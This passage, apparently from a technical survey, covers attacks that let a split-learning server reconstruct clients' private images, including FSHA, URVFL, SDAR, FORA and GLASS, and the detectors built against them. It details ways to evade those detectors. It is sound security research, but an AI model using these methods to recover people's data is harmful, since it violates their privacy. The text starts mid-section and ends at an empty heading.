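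The final error was nearly the same at all four split points, and a deeper client network only slowed the attack. In the passive attacks on split inference, reconstruction quality fell sharply with depth. Under FSHA, the false gradient trains the client's layers to keep the detail that the decoder needs instead of training them for classification.

However, none of the four splits was a real bottleneck. Going by the listed layer sizes, the deepest one sends 16,384 numbers for a 64-by-64 colour photo, which has only 12,288 pixel values. A client network that sent far fewer numbers would limit even an active attacker.

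In the main tests, the public images came from the validation part of the same dataset, which is close to the best case for the attacker. Pasquini and colleagues then tried less suitable public data:

- **Other faces.** They attacked CelebA using UTKFace, which covers ages from 0 to 116 and a wider range of ethnicities, and the error barely changed. In the reverse test, the server reconstructed infants and greyscale photos, although CelebA has neither.
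- **A missing digit.** In ten attacks on MNIST, they removed a different digit from the public set each time. The error on the missing digit was usually only slightly higher than on the others. Zero was the exception, though the reconstructed zeros were still readable.
- **Missing kinds of object.** They attacked Tiny ImageNet with a public set covering only ten kinds of animal and vehicle, so about 95% of the private classes were new to the attacker. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details.
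- **Skin lesions.** A public set of 900 images was enough to reconstruct pictures from a more varied collection of about 10,000.

The missing-digit test shows that the decoder can combine strokes from other digits into one it has never seen, rather than just return the nearest public image. However, *CausShield* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that attacks of this kind often produce limited reconstructions when the split is deep or the public data differ from the private data. Pasquini and colleagues saw little sign of either problem with faces, but the altered colours on Tiny ImageNet suggest that a large enough difference in the data does matter.

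### Steering towards a single attribute

To infer only one attribute of each private image, the server can replace the decoder with a classifier $C$. It trains the pilot and the classifier on public images labelled with that attribute, using the cross-entropy between $C(\tilde{f}(x_{\text{pub}}))$ and the label. The rest of the attack is unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues used a single linear layer for $C$, which forces the pilot to separate the attribute's values cleanly in its codes. The false gradients then train the client's network to separate them in the same way in its features.

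The server inferred gender from face photos with more than 90% accuracy, using different combinations of CelebA and UTKFace as the private and public sets. This took fewer rounds than full reconstruction. On the AT&T photos, the server identified with perfect accuracy which of 40 people each training image showed. It needed labelled photos of all 40 people in advance, so it could not identify a stranger.

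### Checking the gradients for signs of the task

Pasquini and colleagues expected clients to have trouble noticing the attack. A client cannot test the full model because it holds only part of it. In the U-shaped form, where the client calculates the loss, the server can also train a model honestly and send the client that model's outputs so that the loss keeps falling. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) still lists the lack of robust ways to verify training as a weakness of split learning.

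However, the loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ does not contain the labels. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) used this to build the first detector. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels and discards the resulting update. If the server is training a classifier, the gradients from these fake batches should be larger than the regular ones and point in a different direction. If it is running FSHA, the labels do not affect the gradients.

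Let $F$ be the fake gradients and $R$ the regular ones, which the client also divides at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$ for comparison. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the sums of two sets of gradients, and $d$ the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\, d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\, d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon}$$

and converts it to a score between 0 and 1, where a low score suggests an attack. The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

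Erdoğan and colleagues ran 100 attacks and 100 honest trainings on each dataset with a threshold of 0.9. The "fast" policy raises the alarm at the first low score after a short initial period. The averaging policy uses the mean of the last ten scores, and the voting policy averages the scores in groups and raises the alarm if most of the group averages are low. All three policies detected every attack during the first pass through the training data. The table gives the share of honest runs that set off a false alarm, then how far into that first pass the client detected an attack.

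| Policy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% / 1.6% | 9% / 1.6% | 20% / 11% | 90% / 12% |
| Average of last ten | 0% / 14% | 3% / 14% | 29% / 20% | 75% / 14% |
| Voting | 0% / 55% | 0% / 55% | 2% / 70% | 11% / 65% |

A 100% detection rate means little when the detector also flags 90% of honest servers. False alarms are more common on harder tasks because wrong labels change the gradients less when the model has barely learned to classify. Random labels added about 60 degrees to the angle between gradients on MNIST, but only about 10 degrees on the CIFAR datasets. Waiting reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time. Under the fast policy, the attacker recovered little more than noise. By the time the voting policy detected the attack, the CIFAR reconstructions still lacked distinguishing features, but those of digits and clothing were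 more accurate.

The server can also recognise the fake batches. In *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, Fu, Ma and colleagues describe the SplitSpy attack, in which the server trains a separate, honest classifier. If that classifier assigns a label a very low probability for an input, the label is probably fake, so the server returns an honest gradient for that input and false gradients for the rest. SplitGuard's scores for this server were in the same range as for an honest one. The example reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.66 to 0.67, about the same as FSHA's with no detector, whereas SplitGuard had cut FSHA's SSIM to 0.09.

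### A detector that sends nothing false

Fu and colleagues presented their own detector, the Gradients Scrutinizer, at the NDSS security conference in 2023. It only analyses the gradients that the client receives anyway, so the server has no fake batches to find. In honest classification, gradients for two images with the same label tend to be more alike than gradients for images with different labels. The client computes the cosine similarity of every pair in a batch and combines three signals:

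- the gap between the average similarity of same-label pairs and that of different-label pairs, which should be large in honest training
- how far these averages stray from a smooth curve over time, since adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training
- how much the two ranges of similarity overlap, which should be little in honest training

Fu and colleagues' proof that FSHA gives every class the same expected gradient, because its loss does not use the labels, fails because the gradient still depends on the image's features, which differ between a 1 and an 8. Their measurements are better evidence. The detector caught FSHA at step 59 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, before the server could reconstruct anything meaningful. Step 59 is the earliest the detector can decide, because it starts at step 50 and uses a window of ten steps. This detection time can't be compared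 directly with SplitGuard's 100%, which is a rate over many runs.

The detector also caught SplitSpy and four attacks designed to evade it. In one of them, the server mixed false gradients with honest ones, giving the honest ones 80% of the weight. On MNIST and CelebA, the mixture looked honest at first, but the honest gradients shrank as the classifier improved, and the false ones came to dominate. Detection was less reliable with batches of 16 images instead of 64 and on a version of MNIST with uneven classes.

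Both detectors depend on several settings that the client has to choose by hand. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting the client learn what honest gradients look like. Before training with the server, the client briefly trains the whole network, including a stand-in for the server's layers, on about 1% of its data. It then applies a standard outlier test to the gradients from the real server and stops training if most of the recent ones are outliers. *SplitOut* reports nearly perfect detection of the existing hijacking attacks, including one that evades SplitGuard, with almost no false alarms. However, the client must be able to run the full network briefly, and many clients use split learning because they can't.

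### Putting the labels back into the false gradient

URVFL, which Yao and colleagues presented at NDSS in 2025, is a steering attack designed to pass the label-based checks. It targets vertical federated learning, a relative of split learning in which several parties hold different information about the same people or images. The attacker is the party that holds the labels, along with some of the information, and trains the upper layers on features the other parties send.

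Adding the classification loss to FSHA's loss does not hide the attack. Yao and colleagues tried this on MNIST and SplitGuard still detected it, as Erdoğan and colleagues had found with an average of the two losses. URVFL instead uses a discriminator that predicts class and origin together, learning for each label to distinguish the clients' features from the codes of the attacker's encoder. The false gradient pushes the features of a cat image towards the encoder's codes for cats, so it changes with the label, much as a gradient from honest training would.

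The labels also help with the matching problem. In the black-and-white example, if the labels are "black" and "white", the discriminator can detect a client network that swaps the two codes. Consistent with this, the average cosine distance between an input's features and its code from the attacker's encoder was lower than under FSHA, falling from 0.09 to 0.03 on MNIST and from 0.31 to 0.21 on Tiny ImageNet.

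In the image experiments, the attacker held half of each picture and reconstructed the other half. The table gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM. When a detector flagged an attack, the client stopped updating its layers.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSHA, no detector | 22.8 / 0.89 | 19.8 / 0.53 | 15.9 / 0.22 |
| FSHA, SplitGuard | 10.4 / 0.19 | 13.3 / 0.13 | 12.6 / 0.04 |
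| FSHA, Gradients Scrutinizer | 11.2 / 0.22 | 15.2 / 0.31 | 12.5 / 0.06 |
| URVFL, with or without either detector | 25.1 / 0.94 | 21.1 / 0.59 | 17.6 / 0.30 |

URVFL has the same scores with and without a detector because neither detector flagged it, even though Yao and colleagues set a strict threshold for Gradients Scrutinizer. They flagged any average score below 0.8, while Fu and colleagues had used 0.49. They averaged the scores over time because single scores had led to frequent misjudgements. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, URVFL's individual scores were below the threshold at the start, so a client that reacted to single scores might have caught it, but with more false alarms.

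URVFL's results on tabular data are less impressive. Yao and colleagues standardised each column, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. URVFL's error was 0.42 on credit card records but 1.38 on network traffic records. The error on network traffic was lower than that of any earlier attack they tested, but probably no better than guessing the average.

URVFL also requires more than FSHA. The attacker needs the labels and a labelled auxiliary set with complete records. In the main tests, this set was a tenth the size of the training set. Replacing the auxiliary digits with pictures of clothing raised the error on MNIST from 0.013 to at least 0.108. Spreading the private columns of the network traffic data over five clients instead of one raised the error from 1.38 to 1.98.

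Reconstruction was also more accurate when the attacker held part of each record. When Yao and colleagues targeted 30% of the credit card columns, the error was 0.52 when the attacker held the other 70%, but 0.83 when the attacker held none, as in ordinary split learning. They varied this share only on tabular data, so it is unclear how well URVFL would reconstruct photos from a client who holds the whole image.

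Yao and colleagues describe a way to detect URVFL, although their title calls the attack "undetectable". The lengths of its gradients are clearly distributed differently from those in honest training, being shorter and more uniform on images and longer and more spread out on tabular data. A client could train locally on public data for a few hundred steps to learn the usual distribution, then stop training with the server if its gradients differ. They show the distributions but do not report how often such a test would catch the attack or accuse an honest server. They also did not test URVFL against SplitOut, which likewise learns a baseline from local training.

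## A server that only watches and imitates the client's network

SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut all check the gradients that the server returns for signs of an attack. A passive server returns the correct gradients, which contain no such signs. But a passive server also can't train the client's network to become easier to invert. It has to imitate a network that it never sees and whose weights change at every step. The imitation must be close enough that a decoder trained on it also works on the real features.

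Zhu and colleagues built such an attack, SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularization), and presented it at the NDSS conference in 2025. The results below come from the corrected version of their paper.

### A decoder that works only on the attacker's own features

They first tried a simpler attack, which failed. The server holds public images $x'$ with labels $y'$. After each ordinary training step, it freezes its layers $h$ and trains a shadow model $\hat f$ so that $h(\hat f(x'))$ gives the right labels. It also trains a decoder $\hat f^{-1}$ to turn the shadow model's features back into the public images. The query-free attacker of He and colleagues trained a shadow model on the same loss, but against a finished network. Here the server repeats the training in every round to keep up with the client.

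The main test used CIFAR-10 photos and ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer classifier with nine blocks of layers. The client had half of the photos and the server had the other half. At split level 7, the client keeps the first seven blocks, or 15 layers, and sends 4,096 numbers per photo, more than the photo's 3,072 pixel values. The decoder reconstructed the server's own photos accurately, but it produced murky images from the client's features, and its error on them never stabilized.

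Zhu and colleagues blame overfitting to the public images and a difference in distribution between the two sets. The second cause seems minor when both sets come from CIFAR-10. A more basic problem, which also affects He and colleagues' attack, is that the classification loss doesn't determine the features. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which introduced a competing attack called FORA, illustrates this with heat maps of three smile detectors trained with the same settings but different random seeds. The detectors respond to different parts of the same face.

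### Adding two discriminators

SDAR therefore also trains the shadow model to produce features that resemble the client's. A discriminator $D_1$ learns to tell the two apart by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{D_1} = -\log D_1(f(x)) - \log\left(1 - D_1(\hat f(x'))\right),$$

while the shadow model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\hat f} = \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\left(h(\hat f(x')),\, y'\right) - \lambda_1 \log D_1(\hat f(x')).$$

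The last term falls as $D_1$ misclassifies the shadow model's features as the client's. FSHA trains the client's network to fool the discriminator, whereas SDAR trains only the attacker's shadow model to do so.

The classification loss also helps with FSHA's matching problem, much as labels do in URVFL, because $h$ would predict the wrong labels if the shadow model swapped the codes of two classes.

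The second discriminator, $D_2$, judges images. The server can run its decoder on the client's real features $z$, and although it has no originals to compare the results with, it can check whether they look like photos. $D_2$ learns to distinguish public photos from decoded private ones, and the decoder learns to fool it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{D_2} = -\log D_2(x') - \log\left(1 - D_2(\hat f^{-1}(z))\right),$$

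$$\mathcal{L}_{\hat f^{-1}} = \left\| \hat f^{-1}(\hat f(x')) - x' \right\|^2 - \lambda_2 \log D_2(\hat f^{-1}(z)).$$

The weights are small, with $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.00001$, so that the adversarial terms do not dominate. In ordinary split learning, the server also knows the private labels. SDAR gives these labels to the decoder and both discriminators as an extra input, which lets $D_1$ compare features within the same class, such as those of cats with those of other cats.

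Zhu and colleagues removed these parts in turn at split level 7. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Version of SDAR | MSE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0212 |
| Without labels as an input | 0.0229 |
| Without $D_2$ (images) | 0.0234 |
| Without $D_1$ (features) | 0.0579 |
| Without either discriminator | 0.0607 |

For comparison, a uniformly grey picture would have an MSE of about 0.064, based on the pixel statistics of CIFAR-10. Without $D_1$, the attack is barely better than that. Removing $D_2$ raised the error by only 0.0022, which is close to the standard deviation between runs (0.0015 to 0.0019), although the paper calls every component crucial.

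The benefit of $D_2$ may be larger than MSE shows, since a discriminator on images mainly makes them more realistic, and the comparison includes no perceptual metric. Training for realism often increases pixel error, but it did not here, possibly because the $D_2$ term is the only part of the decoder's loss that uses the client's real features.

### Private labels and random label flipping

In U-shaped split learning, the server has neither the private labels nor the last layers. SDAR adds a second shadow model to imitate those layers and trains it together with the first. The two shadow models can then memorise the public images without behaving like the client's layers on other images. To discourage this, the server randomises each public label with probability $p$, which was 0.2 for ResNet-20.

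The reconstruction error at split level 7 rose only slightly, to 0.0247. The second shadow model also predicts the private labels, with an accuracy of 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 73.8% on CIFAR-100 and 37.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Without label flipping, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply, in the worst case to almost zero. Zhu and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the server's layers, which were trained on the private images and retain information about them.

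They chose $\lambda_1$ and $p$ for the U-shaped tests by trying several values and keeping the best. A real server could also run the attack repeatedly on stored features, but it would have to pick the best result without seeing the originals.

### How much SDAR recovered

The table gives the MSE on CIFAR-10 in ordinary split learning. PlainNet-20 is ResNet-20 without the skip connections that carry a block's input past its layers. PCAT and UnSplit are other passive attacks.

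| Attack and target | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR, ResNet-20 | 0.0084 | 0.0118 | 0.0140 | 0.0212 |
| PCAT, ResNet-20 | 0.0237 | 0.0337 | 0.0382 | 0.0568 |
| UnSplit, ResNet-20 | 0.0667 | 0.0673 | 0.0679 | 0.0663 |
| SDAR, PlainNet-20 | 0.0144 | 0.0217 | 0.0260 | 0.0350 |
| PCAT, PlainNet-20 | 0.0341 | 0.0434 | 0.0461 | 0.0591 |

At level 7 on ResNet-20, SDAR's error was 63% lower than PCAT's. SDAR also came close to FSHA's error without interfering with training, although FSHA's example images looked slightly better.

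In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) reran SDAR in U-shaped training with its published settings, as a baseline for a defence, and obtained an MSE of 0.0076 on unprotected features. Their description of the split points is inconsistent, but this MSE fits level 4, where Zhu and colleagues reported 0.0085.

### What makes the attack easier or harder

SDAR needs few public images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 at level 7, the error rose from 0.0212 to 0.0248 when the server had a tenth as many images as the client, and to 0.0297 when it had a twentieth. The size of the public set mattered more in harder settings. With PlainNet-20 on Tiny ImageNet, cutting the set to a twentieth raised the error from 0.0419 to 0.0650.

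Missing classes also had a limited effect. On CIFAR-100, the error was 0.0220 with all 100 classes in the public set, 0.0231 with five missing and 0.0329 with ten missing. The last figure varied much more between runs. Extra classes in the public set are a bigger obstacle. The shadow model trains on the client's classification task, so the public set can't include classes that the task lacks. A server could not, for example, use CIFAR-100 to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier.

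The server doesn't need to know the client's architecture. When Zhu and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 with a shadow model that had no skip connections, the error at level 7 was 0.0258. Clients with different data made the attack somewhat harder. On Tiny ImageNet, the error rose from 0.0300 for one client to 0.0419 when ten clients each held 20 of the 200 classes.

A deeper split reduces what the attacker recovers but gives the client more of the work. At level 9, the client runs every convolutional layer and the server has only 650 parameters. Even at that level, the error was still falling when training ended.

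Wider networks, by contrast, were generally easier to attack, because the client sends more numbers per image. Zhu and colleagues found this by halving and doubling the number of filters in each layer. The effect was weak for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, possibly because the client already sends enough numbers at the standard width. They argue that earlier attacks looked stronger than they were because they targeted wide networks and the client kept few layers.

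### UnSplit: no public data

UnSplit, by Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, who also designed SplitGuard, uses no auxiliary data at all. The server must know the client network's architecture. It starts with a randomly initialised copy $\hat f$ and a grey picture $\hat x$, and alternately adjusts the two to minimise

$$\left\| \hat f(\hat x) - z \right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat x).$$

The server runs He and colleagues' white-box search, but it must also infer the client's network. This makes the problem much harder, because different networks and inputs can produce the same features. For example, a client that sends the number 6 may have doubled a 3 or tripled a 2.

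On ResNet-20, UnSplit's error was about 0.067 at every split level, slightly higher than a grey picture would give. At level 7, UnSplit took nearly two hours per batch on half of a high-end graphics card, while a training step with SDAR took 0.17 seconds.

UnSplit does better on simple images and shallow networks. Cihangiroglu and colleagues reran it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and obtained recognisable digits and outlines of clothing. The MSE for the digits, excluding the black background, was 0.13, so a typical pixel was off by about 36% of the range from black to white. This error is hard to reconcile with their description of the results as nearly pixel-perfect.

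### PCAT: guidance from the server's own layers

Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, developed an attack much like the version of SDAR without discriminators. The server trains a "pseudo-client" to work with its own layers while the real training is under way. To refine the attack, the server picks public images with the same labels as the client's current batch and waits until the network has begun to learn before training the pseudo-client.

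The main aim was to train a pseudo-client that copies what the client's layers do, so that the server could run the whole classifier without the client. In one experiment with only ten MNIST images, one per digit, a classifier trained from scratch was 51% accurate. Training a pseudo-client against the finished server layers raised this to 83%, and training it against the layers as they changed during training raised it to about 91%. With the intermediate versions, the pseudo-client apparently follows a similar course of learning to the real client's.

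To reconstruct images, the server trains a decoder on the pseudo-client's features. It then refines each decoded image until the pseudo-client's features for that image match those the client sent. Gao and Zhang obtained recognisable images of the digit 3 and a deer, although the server had no examples of either class.

The pseudo-client's features still differed noticeably from the client's. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of features on CIFAR-10 photos and found 0.20 for UnSplit, 0.59 for PCAT and 0.81 for FORA, where 1 means the same direction.

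### FORA: matching the features alone

FORA ignores the server's layers and the labels. It trains the shadow model only to make its features resemble the client's, using a discriminator and a second measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. A kernel $k(a,b)$ scores how similar two feature vectors are. For shadow features $u, u'$ and client features $v, v'$, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[k(u,u')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(v,v')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(u,v)\right].$$

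The measure is zero when vectors from different sets are on average as similar as vectors from the same set. With a suitable kernel, that happens only if the two distributions are identical. FORA uses a weighted mixture of kernels to compare the features at several scales. Unlike a discriminator, this measure doesn't need training. When split learning ends, the server trains a decoder on the finished shadow model and applies it to the client's last set of features.

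*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested FORA with public images from datasets other than the private ones. The server used 5,000 CINIC-10 images to attack CIFAR-10, excluding any that overlap with it, and 10,000 FFHQ faces to attack CelebA. The target network was MobileNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for CelebA. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Attack and private data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
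|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORA, CIFAR-10 | 25.87 | 22.19 | 18.93 | 10.45 |
| PCAT, CIFAR-10 | 22.10 | 17.29 | 13.18 | 11.08 |
| UnSplit, CIFAR-10 | 11.03 | 10.48 | 11.14 | 8.62 |
| FORA, CelebA | 17.72 | 17.11 | 14.19 | 13.00 |
| PCAT, CelebA | 13.45 | 12.05 | 11.63 | 10.60 |
| UnSplit, CelebA | 9.26 | 8.70 | 10.66 | 7.94 |

FORA beat PCAT in almost every setting, even though PCAT received 5% of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the private faces. The exception, at layer 4 on CIFAR-10, means little because both attacks failed there, judging by the roughly 12 dB that a grey picture would score on the usual scale.

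The source of the public faces strongly affected FORA's reconstructions. With layer 2 as the split point, PSNR on CelebA was 17.11 dB with FFHQ faces and 21.55 dB with other CelebA faces. The paper suggests that this is because face datasets differ in how their photos are selected and aligned. FSHA was much less sensitive to the source when it attacked CelebA with faces from UTKFace, perhaps because an active server can train the client's network to fit its public data. On CIFAR-10, using other CIFAR-10 images instead of CINIC-10 improved FORA by only 0.6 dB.

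FORA can also reconstruct classes that its public data lacks. PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.19 to 20.44 dB when the public set contained only vehicles, and to 18.43 dB when it contained only animals.

### Comparing the four attacks

| Attack | Public images | Labels for them | Client's architecture | Uses the server's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | none | no | required | no |
| PCAT | yes | yes | helpful | yes |
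| FORA | yes | no | not needed | no |
| SDAR | yes | yes | helpful | yes |

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* criticises PCAT for relying on a portion of the private data. Gao and Zhang gave the server some of the client's images in many of their tests, but they also ran the attack with separate images from the same dataset and with photos from ImageNet. The pseudo-client became less accurate as the public images became less like the private ones.

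PCAT's reported strength depends heavily on the target. Gao and Zhang obtained fairly clear CIFAR-10 photos from VGG16, a wide network, when the client kept at most four convolutional layers. Zhu and colleagues tested PCAT on ResNet-20 with 15 layers on the client, and the reconstructions were only slightly better than a grey picture. They had to write their own version of PCAT because its code was not public, so their implementation could explain part of the gap.

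Neither the SDAR paper nor the FORA paper tests the other's attack. Cihangiroglu and colleagues reran both, but with different split points and numbers of features. Their rerun of FORA on CIFAR-10 had an LPIPS of 0.467, worse than the 0.120 to 0.381 in the FORA paper for the first three split points. The evidence therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger on the same network. FORA is easier to deploy because it needs no labels. SDAR has better evidence for deep splits, where FORA's only CIFAR-10 test at layer 4 failed.

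### Countermeasures tried against SDAR and FORA

Zhu and colleagues tested changes to the client's training on CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10, all at split level 7. Penalties on large weights had no clear effect on SDAR. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had little more effect. At a rate of 0.8, it raised SDAR's reconstruction error on CIFAR-100 only from 0.0220 to 0.0250 but cut training accuracy from 96% to 40%. The server can apply the same settings to its shadow model, which then imitates their effect.

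The third defence penalises the statistical dependence between inputs and features. For a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the training loss becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{dCor}(f(x), x),$$

where the distance correlation $\mathrm{dCor}$ is zero when the two are independent. Zhu and colleagues included the same penalty in the shadow model's training and concluded that the defence is not viable, because it costs too much accuracy. That is true at $\alpha = 0.8$, where training accuracy fell to 75%. At $\alpha = 0.4$, however, the error nearly doubled to 0.0414 while training accuracy fell by only two points, to 94%. They do not report how this affected accuracy on new images.

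The FORA paper also describes the effect of defences as limited, but its results for noise are less discouraging for clients. Adding strong noise to the features lowered the PSNR of FORA's reconstructions on CIFAR-10 from 22.19 to 14.35 dB and their SSIM from 0.83 to 0.39, while the classifier's test accuracy fell only from 71.25% to 70.62%.

### Later passive attacks

In May 2026, Cihangiroglu and colleagues still described SDAR as the state of the art among passive attacks. Other designs are mostly variations on the same components. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, describes one called ZETA, which also trains a shadow model on public data without disturbing the client's training.

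*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers two more attacks. Improved PCAT deals with clients that disguise their labels, for example by sending "3" whenever they mean "7". Such labels mislead the original PCAT, so the improved version trains its own replacement for the server's final layers. MAERA, like SDAR, combines the classification loss with a discriminator that compares features.

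An attacker can sometimes imitate a client's language model using public weights, because clients often fine-tune a public model and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. In an attack called BiSR, which Liu and colleagues also describe, the server uses the public layers as its shadow model and trains a decoder on them. It then uses the decoder's output to guide a search for text that would produce the gradients it observed. Politis and Pappas's beam search on GPT-2 lost little token accuracy when it used the public layers.

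## Searching a pretrained image generator for matching features

Passive attackers in split learning spend most of their effort imitating a client network they cannot see. In split inference, the server often has that network already, because a service provider usually holds the whole model before splitting it. The attacker still has to make up for the information missing from the features, and can do so with a generator pretrained on public face photos. The attacker searches the generator's latent codes for an image whose features match the ones received, instead of training a decoder.

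The method was already in use for photo restoration. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) enlarged tiny pictures of faces by searching for a realistic face that shrinks to the given picture. Feature inversion is the same problem, with the client network replacing the shrinking step. Li and colleagues presented such an attack, GLASS (GAN-based latent space search), at NeurIPS 2023.

### What the search minimises

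Let $G$ be the generator, whose weights stay fixed, and $u$ a latent code. GLASS begins by solving

$$\hat u = \arg\min_u \; \left\| f(G(u)) - z \right\|^2 + \lambda R(u) + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(G(u)),$$

and the reconstruction is $G(\hat u)$. This is He and colleagues' white-box search (rMLE) with the latent code in place of the pixels, so backpropagation runs through the generator as well as the client network. Because rMLE changes the pixels directly, it can end on an image that looks like nothing at all.

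In the two-pixel example, an attacker who searched a generator trained on such pictures would never get the grey answer. They would get one of the two real candidates, depending on which code the search started from.

The penalty $R$ keeps the code within the range that the generator knows. In training, $G$ received codes whose entries came from a standard normal distribution. An unrestricted search can move to a very different code, which produces a distorted image whose features happen to match. For a code whose entries have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is proportional to

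$$\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2 - 1,$$

which is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1.

Menon and colleagues explain that penalising the code's length fails because it pulls the code towards zero, whereas a random vector of 512 standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. They therefore searched only the sphere with that radius. The penalty in GLASS also avoids the problem, since a code with mean 0 and variance 1 has a length of exactly $\sqrt{512}$.

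A total variation penalty again discourages speckle, but it matters much less here because the generator's images are already smooth. Li and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01, compared with 1.5 to 2 in the older searches.

### StyleGAN's latent spaces

Both GLASS and PULSE use StyleGAN, a family of generators best known for realistic faces. In a StyleGAN generator, a mapping network turns the latent code $u$, from a space called $\mathcal{Z}$, into a style vector $w$. A synthesis network then builds the image from coarse to fine, and each of its layers receives a copy of $w$. Early layers set overall characteristics such as pose, and later ones add details such as freckles.

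A 64-by-64 image requires ten copies of $w$, which are normally identical. An attacker can also change each copy separately, which gives a larger space called $\mathcal{W}^+$. With the usual 512 numbers per copy, a code in $\mathcal{W}^+$ has 5,120 numbers.

GLASS searches $\mathcal{Z}$ first. A small change to $u$ can alter many aspects of the face at once, so the search makes large jumps and is less likely to get stuck at a poor match. GLASS then converts the result to ten style vectors and continues in $\mathcal{W}^+$, where it can adjust one aspect of the face without changing the others.

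The larger space lets the attacker match the victim more closely, but it weakens the prior. Menon and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found codes for pictures of cats in such a space, even though the generator was trained on faces. The second search in GLASS also drops the penalty $R$, so it relies mostly on its starting point to stay among realistic faces.

### A learned starting point

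Features from a deep split point contain little spatial information, so the search in $\mathcal{Z}$ tends to stop at a poor match. GLASS++ replaces this first stage with an encoder that maps the received features directly to a code in $\mathcal{W}^+$.

To train the encoder, the attacker runs public photos through the client network and encodes the resulting features. The generator turns each code into an image. The loss combines the feature distance and LPIPS distance between this image and the original photo with a penalty on the size of the code. For each victim, the attacker starts from the encoder's output and refines it with 8,000 steps of search in $\mathcal{W}^+$. GLASS++ is therefore partly a trained decoder, with a fixed generator as its last stage.

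### Results on small faces

Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 classifier that labels CelebA faces as attractive or not. They trained it on 80,525 photos of 3,000 people and trained StyleGAN on photos of the other people in the dataset. The table lists LPIPS, then SSIM, at five split points from shallow to deep, with no defence. LM (likelihood maximisation) is an earlier search that uses no public photos. It adjusts the weights of an untrained image network until the network's output has the right features. The inverse network is He and colleagues' trained decoder.

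| Attack | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM | 0.046 / 0.956 | 0.131 / 0.874 | 0.298 / 0.723 | 0.536 / 0.517 | 0.842 / 0.225 |
| Inverse network | 0.026 / 0.961 | 0.248 / 0.757 | 0.289 / 0.685 | 0.295 / 0.632 | 0.377 / 0.476 |
| GLASS | 0.032 / 0.971 | 0.097 / 0.876 | 0.140 / 0.808 | 0.252 / 0.644 | 0.374 / 0.338 |
| GLASS++ | 0.037 / 0.967 | 0.065 / 0.924 | 0.128 / 0.833 | 0.183 / 0.736 | 0.293 / 0.499 |

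At block 3, GLASS reduced LPIPS from 0.298 to 0.140 compared with LM, and GLASS++ raised SSIM from 0.685 to 0.833 compared with the inverse network. Each figure is an average over only 40 images, so the small differences at block 1 mean little. The gains at blocks 3 and 4 are large enough to take seriously. (Li and colleagues also ran both attacks against seven defences.)

GLASS did less well at block 5 than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues write that it reconstructed faces with features "highly similar to the ground truth", but its mean squared error was 0.313, about twice the inverse network's 0.149. GLASS's sharper images can't fully explain the gap, even though perfect realism can require up to double the error under Blau and Michaeli's theorem. GLASS++ had a much better LPIPS than the inverse network at almost the same pixel error, 0.157. Much of GLASS's error probably came from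 a bad starting point.

The advantage is also smaller on other networks. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) retested GLASS on two widely used vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, with ten photos each from a face dataset and two collections of everyday images. GLASS used a generator trained on faces or on ImageNet, depending on the photo. After three transformer layers, GLASS had an LPIPS of 0.056 on CLIP and 0.049 on DINOv2, while LM had 0.021 and 0.025. When the features still determine the image, the generator seems to make the reconstruction worse because it cannot produce that exact image.

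After twelve layers, GLASS did much better than LM on DINOv2 (0.408 against 0.619) but only slightly better on CLIP (0.579 against 0.602). It reconstructed faces well but left obvious artefacts in ImageNet photos. The search was also slow, taking 21 minutes per run on CLIP with the face generator and 97 minutes with the ImageNet one, compared with 7 minutes for rMLE.

### Opening the generator block by block

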